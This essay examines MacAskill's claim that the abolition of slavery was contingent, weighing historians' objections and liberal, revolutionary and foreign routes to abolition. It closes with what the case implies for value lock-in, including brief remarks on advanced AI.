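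### Liberal ideas

The historian David Eltis holds that a general shift in thinking in north-western Europe towards liberalism and free markets made abolition very likely. Once people accepted that everyone had equal rights, they were under pressure to oppose slavery in order to be consistent.

MacAskill answers that people can live with moral inconsistencies for a long time. Liberal societies ban some drugs but allow the sale of alcohol, and they punish cruelty to dogs while keeping billions of animals in factory farms. They have also accepted forced labour. The United States conscripted almost two million men during the Vietnam War, and from 1901 Mississippi ran Parchman Farm, a profitable prison that made inmates work much as slaves had on plantations. The worst practices there ended only in the 1970s, under pressure from the courts. MacAskill also quotes Sinha, who calls the Enlightenment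 a "mixed blessing" for Africans because it supplied arguments for enslaving them as well as for freeing them. Immanuel Kant, for example, wrote that Black people and Native Americans could not govern themselves and served only as slaves.

Kaufmann and Pape's account of Britain also counts against Eltis. They find that most Britons had long thought slavery violated the right to liberty, yet before the early 1780s there was no significant support for acting against it. In their view, a religious minority drove the campaign because they wanted to purge England of corruption and saw slavery as part of it. The three largest Protestant groups outside the Church of England made up only about 3.5 percent of adults in 1807. They succeeded because the main parties were so evenly matched that their support was worth having.

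Other liberal countries offer a rough comparison. The Netherlands was among the most commercial and tolerant societies in Europe, but its antislavery movement was small, and it did not free the slaves in its Caribbean colonies until 1863, thirty years after Britain. In France, Montesquieu and Condorcet both denounced slavery, but the French abolitionist society began only after its founder had visited London and met Clarkson, and lasting emancipation came in 1848, fifteen years after Britain. Both countries might have taken much longer if Britain had not gone first. The comparison therefore shows that liberal ideas were slow to produce abolition without a strong movement, but it does not establish how long they would have taken without Britain's example.

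The writer Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, thinks MacAskill has amply proved that the abolitionists made slavery end sooner, but is not convinced that it would otherwise have survived until 1950, let alone until today. The abolitionists may have been the leading edge of a wider movement that would have produced other campaigners had they failed.

This is a serious objection, because MacAskill's evidence about costs and lobbying shows only how hard abolition was at the time. The best answer is that critics of slavery had been publishing for a century before 1787 without starting a national campaign, so having willing replacements was not enough. But the public of 1850 would have been more literate and had more votes, so a replacement would have had an easier task. Some campaigners expected a long wait. In 1824 the abolitionist leader Thomas Fowell Buxton would reportedly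 have been satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years.

### Revolt and war

In all these arguments, free people would sooner or later have decided to end slavery. Eric Schliesser complains on Crooked Timber that MacAskill's account is similar, because it credits the end of slavery to moral change rather than to revolution, war and payments to slaveholders. He does not recall any mention of the American Civil War in the book, and says that readers who have never heard of the Haitian Revolution will not learn what it was. *What We Owe the Past* similarly finds that MacAskill mentions enslaved people's resistance only in passing.

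The complaint about payments is unfair, since MacAskill emphasizes the £20 million. His omission of the Civil War is harder to defend, because the war led to the freeing of about four million people, roughly five times as many as Britain had freed. Sinha, one of the five historians MacAskill consulted, goes further than Schliesser, arguing in *The Slave's Cause* (2016) that the resistance of enslaved people was central to the abolition movement.

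MacAskill replies that enslaved people have resisted throughout history, so their resistance cannot explain why a successful campaign arose in Britain around 1800 and in no earlier slave society. He cites Brown, who is not surprised that slaves rebel but is surprised that people who benefited from slavery attacked it. This is a good explanation of why Britain had an antislavery movement, but a poor answer to whether slavery needed that movement to end. Constant resistance can end slavery when something else weakens the institution, as happened in Saint-Domingue when revolution and war divided the French.

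The effect of a revolt also depended on who was ready to use it. In France, the rising in Saint-Domingue discredited the abolitionists. In Jamaica, tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled after Christmas 1831, and according to Taylor this persuaded many Britons that keeping slavery would mean repeated bloodshed. Parliament enacted emancipation less than two years later. By then Britain had an experienced antislavery lobby that could present the rebellion as a reason to free the slaves. Without that lobby, Parliament might have only sent more troops.

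The Civil War is also hard to treat as a separate way slavery could have ended. Mouhot credits industrial development with the North's victory, which may explain why the North won but not why the two sides were fighting over slavery. They fought over it partly because Northerners had built their own antislavery movement, in close contact with Britain's. Brown expected a crisis over slavery in both countries, but only because the controversy had already begun.

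### Abolition outside Britain

Two early cases test whether slavery could end only through the British movement. If so, no country would have abolished it without Britain's example or force.

Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, during a war against Britain and seven years before the London committee met. The law freed nobody who was already a slave, and children born to enslaved mothers afterwards had to serve until they were 28. Although Pennsylvania was a state rather than a country, and slavery was marginal to its economy, it plainly did not follow a British lead. But its law grew out of the same Quaker agitation and quarrel over liberty that Brown thinks produced the British movement. The law therefore shows that abolition could happen without the London campaign, but not that it could have happened without the American Revolution.

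Saint-Domingue is a clearer exception, because slavery ended there without Britain's example or force. French commissioners proclaimed emancipation in 1793, two years into the slave uprising, to win the rebels to their side while France was also at war with Spain and Britain. British troops then occupied part of the colony and kept slavery in place there. When Napoleon later tried to regain control, the former slaves defeated his army and founded Haiti.

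Denmark announced in 1792 that it would give up its slave trade, well before Britain did, but it is not a third exception. Its government expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then put pressure on smaller countries, and it preferred to move first. The minister behind the decision, Ernst Schimmelmann, was a reformer and also the largest slaveholder in the Danish West Indies.

Emancipation could therefore happen without Britain, but Kaufmann and Pape estimate that direct British efforts eliminated about 80 percent of the Atlantic slave trade, and that independent French and American decisions account for the rest. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that naval patrols freed some 150,000 people but had at best modest success in reducing the trade, even though they occupied over 14 percent of the British fleet at the campaign's height. The big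 decline came when Brazil, the largest remaining market, banned slave imports in 1850, which Kaufmann and Pape say it did under British coercion.

### One wave

British pressure also makes the later abolitions poor evidence that slavery was bound to end. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, describes how treaties against the slave trade came to link Europe with the Americas, the Arab world, and East and West Africa. Governments joined them for many reasons, including a wish to be on good terms with Britain.

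A few moves away from slavery owed nothing to the British abolition movement. In the sixteenth century the Mughal emperor Akbar freed slaves in India, apparently because he was losing taxpayers and his officers were turning slaves into private followers. China's Yongzheng Emperor reduced several kinds of bondage in the 1720s, probably to weaken the nobility. Islamic revivals in parts of West Africa tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders, but did not object to slavery itself. In England and France slavery gave way to serfdom by the end of the twelfth century, yet both countries later built slave colonies in the Americas.

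These cases suggest that rulers and believers often found reasons to limit slavery, but that the limits seldom became a general or lasting ban. All of the cases come from agricultural societies, so they cannot show what an industrial society would have done. Every country that industrialised after Britain already had the British example.

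## What contingency implies for future moral progress

MacAskill argues that if slavery could easily have survived, then moral progress does not happen by default, and later generations may keep errors as grave as slavery without noticing them. He also argues that some future event could fix one set of values for a very long time, which he calls value lock-in, and that this could make such errors permanent. The history of abolition alone does not show that errors could become permanent, because a reform that might not have happened by now could still have happened later.

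### Agreement and power

Moral changes other than abolition have also spread in a single wave. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in August 2022 that much apparent moral convergence came from one culture becoming very powerful and exporting its customs. Monogamous societies, for example, were the exception for most of history. European powers took monogamy to their colonies, and other countries copied it from rich and militarily strong nations without knowing whether it had contributed to those nations' success.

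Pressure can change what people believe as well as what they do. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of Mormon polygamy in their Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government pressed the Church to end it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

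Today's consensus against slavery may be sincere and still owe much to British pressure. But abolition is a poor guide to how contingent moral changes usually are, since MacAskill chose it partly because he found the case for contingency surprisingly strong. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he does not think every movement is equally contingent.

### Why technology is different

In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Will MacAskill*, MacAskill explained why he thinks technological progress is far less contingent than moral progress. Useful inventions bring wealth and power, so people have strong reasons to make and copy them. If only one of thousands of societies were growing, it would eventually make up almost the whole world economy. Moral improvement has no comparable reward. A society that frees its slaves may even lose trade, as Britain did, to rivals that keep theirs.

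Inventions can still come very late. The Egyptians had an early version of the steam engine in antiquity, though MacAskill concedes that their metalwork may not have been good enough for a proper one. He thinks few inventions since the Industrial Revolution would have come more than a few decades later without their inventors. Norman Borlaug, the crop scientist behind the Green Revolution, sometimes gets credit for saving a billion lives. MacAskill puts the number closer to tens of millions, because other people would soon have made similar advances.

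Moral and technological progress can therefore both be delayed for centuries. They differ because an economy without steam engines keeps falling behind one that has them, whereas slave economies were still growing when campaigners and armies ended slavery. This contrast would weaken if free societies grew faster in the long run, because competition would then favour abolition too.

### A late reform or none at all

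The chance of abolition depends heavily on how much time is available. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a world with legal slavery has a 50 percent chance of abolishing it in every 200-year period, whatever happened before. The chance that slavery lasts 1,000 years is then 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. The chance of abolition therefore rises from 50 percent within 200 years to about 97 percent within 1,000, and it approaches certainty over longer periods.

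Suppose that values lock in after 200 years. Half of these worlds still have slavery then, and they keep it permanently. Measured over a million years on the three-factor test, an abolition at the start has a contingency of about 0.5 with lock-in and about 0.0003 without it. The second figure is so low because the average delay without lock-in would be about 290 years. Nearly all the long-run importance of abolition in this example comes from lock-in, and we can't learn from the events of 1787 to 1833 how likely lock-in is.

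The chance of abolition cannot have been a constant 50 percent throughout history. At that rate, slavery would have had about one chance in 33,000 of lasting 3,000 years, and it lasted longer. The chance must have been much lower for most of the past. It may have risen by the eighteenth century for reasons that would have persisted, such as spreading literacy. Or it may have risen only because of the quarrel with America, in which case it could have fallen again.

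Brown gives another reason to expect the chance of abolition to vary. He thinks one reform can make another more likely, as antislavery did for a women's rights movement and the American civil rights movement did for gay rights. Success in some other campaign might likewise make abolition more likely. The last two rows below are based on an assumed chance of abolition of 20 percent in every 200 years before any related reform, and 80 percent afterwards.

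| Illustrative assumption | Worlds with slavery after 200 years | Worlds with slavery after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 50 percent chance | 50% | 3% |
| The same, with lock-in after 200 years | 50% | 50% |
| 20 percent chance, and no related reform | 80% | 33% |
| 20 percent chance, rising to 80 percent after a related reform in year 200 | 80% | 0.1% |

In Britain the antislavery campaign came early in the chain of reforms, so without it the others might have come later too. Yet Brown believes there would have been some movement towards equality for women even without antislavery. If reform had begun with women's equality, people would probably have turned against slavery later, unless their values had locked in first.

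### How values could lock in

*What We Owe the Future* compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Crooked Timber, 2022), Schliesser objects that the comparison depends on three contentious claims: that society is fairly malleable now, that people can shape future values, and that history is malleable early on and more rigid later. Abolition supports the second claim, at least over a couple of centuries, but counts against the third, because slavery was thousands of years old when campaigners overturned it.

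MacAskill addresses a similar doubt in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He grants that values have always changed, but compares this to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Rulers have failed to control the distant future because they died, their successors had different values, inventions upset the social order, and rivals defeated them. He thinks advanced technology could remove all these obstacles. Rulers might live indefinitely or design successors who agreed with them, and AI systems might enforce a constitution without ever changing their goals. A government that could secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty.

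MacAskill takes his definition of global value lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, only a much smaller range remains, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it. Lock-in can therefore be partial, since a society may still change within that range.

No society has yet locked in its values in this way, so the historical evidence is only of rulers who wanted to. Pope Innocent III, for example, launched a crusade to eradicate the beliefs of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and it killed about 200,000 of them. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson agrees with most of the book but disagrees mainly about lock-in. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that extensive control over the future will become possible this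 century, roughly 210 to 310 years after the London campaign began. At the made-up abolition rate of 50 percent per 200 years, between a third and a half of worlds would still have slavery when such control became possible.

In his August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill connected lock-in with slavery by imagining that ancient Rome was about to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Romans kept slaves, enjoyed watching people kill each other, and thought women's rights absurd. He would worry about what Nero or Caligula would do with the AI even if it stayed safely under human control.

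MacAskill thinks digital beings will probably become sentient at some point. AI models are property today and will remain so unless somebody changes that. In a culture that accepted slavery, the vast majority of beings could then be slaves. Enslaved people in the Americas ran away, rebelled and wrote about what they had suffered, and British campaigners used all of this to argue against slavery. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in their Forethought essay that people could design digital beings never to complain, in which case a campaign to free them would have no such help.

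### Whether today's values are lucky

Patel asked MacAskill why modern Western values should be any good if values depend so much on chance. He said we should have expected mediocre values in advance, and that people naturally favour the values they grew up with. MacAskill accepted this as a starting point, and said that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. But he thinks the modern world has done better than average, because it could have missed out on the abolition of slavery, feminism, liberalism and democracy.

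MacAskill judges these gains by the same modern values whose merit is in question. He and Moorhouse later made much the same point, calling it trivial that values have moved towards modern values. This doesn't weaken the arguments against slavery, but it means a list of modern achievements is not independent evidence that history went well.

Patel then asked whether a lucky world should risk a "long reflection", a period in which society puts off irreversible decisions while people work out what is right. If moral progress is a random walk, a thousand years of reflection might undo the gains. MacAskill replied that values do not change purely at random, because people respond to good moral arguments, though he called this "a weak force, unfortunately". He wants a long reflection to give those arguments time to work.

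Another made-up example shows how much time this force might need. Suppose that chance moves a society's values one unit up or down each century, and that good arguments add a tenth of a unit. After 1,000 years, the arguments have added one unit, while chance has typically moved values by about three, so the society has a 38 percent chance of being morally worse than when it started. The two effects would be about the same size only after 10,000 years. So Patel's worry is reasonable even if MacAskill is right about the force. A society could protect its best gains in the meantime, for example by making the ban on slavery very hard to repeal, but that would itself be a small lock-in.

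### The case for convergence

Optimists can reply that moral argument has been weak only because people have been so bad at it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse quote in their Forethought essay, compares the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Many moral disagreements may come from factual mistakes, or from errors in reasoning that people would admit if shown them. Defenders of slavery, for example, often claimed falsely that enslaved people were naturally inferior. A society with far more knowledge, and with AI advisers that reasoned better than any human, could not go on believing this. If there are moral truths, such a society might discover them whatever moral views it started with, much as it discovers the truths of chemistry. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that, under the right conditions, even a global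 dictator would probably work out what was good and pursue it.

Wealth might help as well. People soon run out of comforts worth buying but can always do more for others, so even a weak wish to do good could determine how a very rich person spends most of their money. People who care about the distant future also tend to save more, so their share of the world's wealth should grow. Not everyone has to agree, because a minority that cares a great deal about some group can pay an indifferent majority to treat that group better. Parliament made roughly this kind of deal when it paid slaveholders £20 million, although the people it freed received none of the money.

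MacAskill thinks these arguments have some force, but he doubts that many people want to reflect in this way. He told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no one who gained power and then hired advisers to change their ideology. He thinks people usually choose factual beliefs that suit their morals, so correcting those beliefs may not change much. Great wealth has not made people very generous either. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that billionaires give away about 6 percent of what their fortunes could earn in a year.

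Reflection could also make people's moral views diverge, just as two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are still close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if there are moral truths, people may find them too strange or demanding to act on, and if there are none, people with different starting points have little reason to reach the same view.

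These replies are about agreement on what would make the future nearly as good as possible, which is a much harder goal than ending slavery. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people with different moral views may agree on the most urgent improvements and disagree only later. Banning slavery would surely be one of those urgent improvements. Their arguments could therefore be right even if enough reflection would have ended slavery almost anywhere.

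### What depends on people

Brown told 80,000 Hours that if cultural progress is not inevitable, "the necessity of human action" takes its place. He sees the world as getting better or worse through people's choices, and finds this a reason for hope rather than despair. MacAskill similarly writes, in a passage that Crooked Timber quotes, that moral progress needs "morally motivated heretics" who can put up with ridicule.

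Even an inevitable reform needs people to work for it. But if a reform is contingent, others may not replace the people who could act and don't. Contingency also makes the results of acting harder to predict. For example, no Quaker in 1750 could have known that a quarrel over colonial taxes would help turn slavery into a political issue.

Brown also warns that people can do great damage in a good cause. By the late nineteenth century, Western Europeans thought of themselves as the people who had abolished slavery, and this became an excuse for colonial rule. They said they were in Africa to stamp out slavery and bring economic development, aims that also served their own interests. Meanwhile, practices almost indistinguishable from slavery continued under other names. Brown still considers the worldwide end of legal slavery an unqualified good. His warning fits his idea of moral capital,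 since people can use a good reputation for bad purposes as well as good ones.

### What MacAskill thinks now

MacAskill has become somewhat more hopeful since 2022. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if civilisation survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. *Convergence and Compromise* reports that he raised this to nearly 10 percent after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and moral bargaining, then settled on 5 to 10 percent. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of that essay, he still calls a near-best future very unlikely "by default".

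According to 80,000 Hours, MacAskill has shifted his work towards artificial general intelligence. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that AI advisers should help people reflect on their values without trying to convert them to a particular moral theory. If many people used such advisers, moral argument might have more influence than it did in the eighteenth century.

Abolition now plays a much smaller part in MacAskill's case. *Convergence and Compromise* mentions slavery only in passing, and *Persistent Path-Dependence* does not discuss abolition at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead consider three explanations for the spread of liberal values. The spread may have been a single wave that could easily have gone another way, an explanation closest to the 2022 book. Industrial and post-industrial economies may favour such values, or countries may adopt them to make trade easier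 and war less likely. They argue that past progress gives little reason to expect more under any of these explanations, especially in a world where human labour has lost its economic value.

As a result, MacAskill's argument about future moral progress now depends less on the dispute over 1787. In 2022, a critic who showed that any industrial society would have abolished slavery would have removed his main historical example. Today MacAskill could accept that critic's account of the past and still doubt that the conditions that ended slavery will last.
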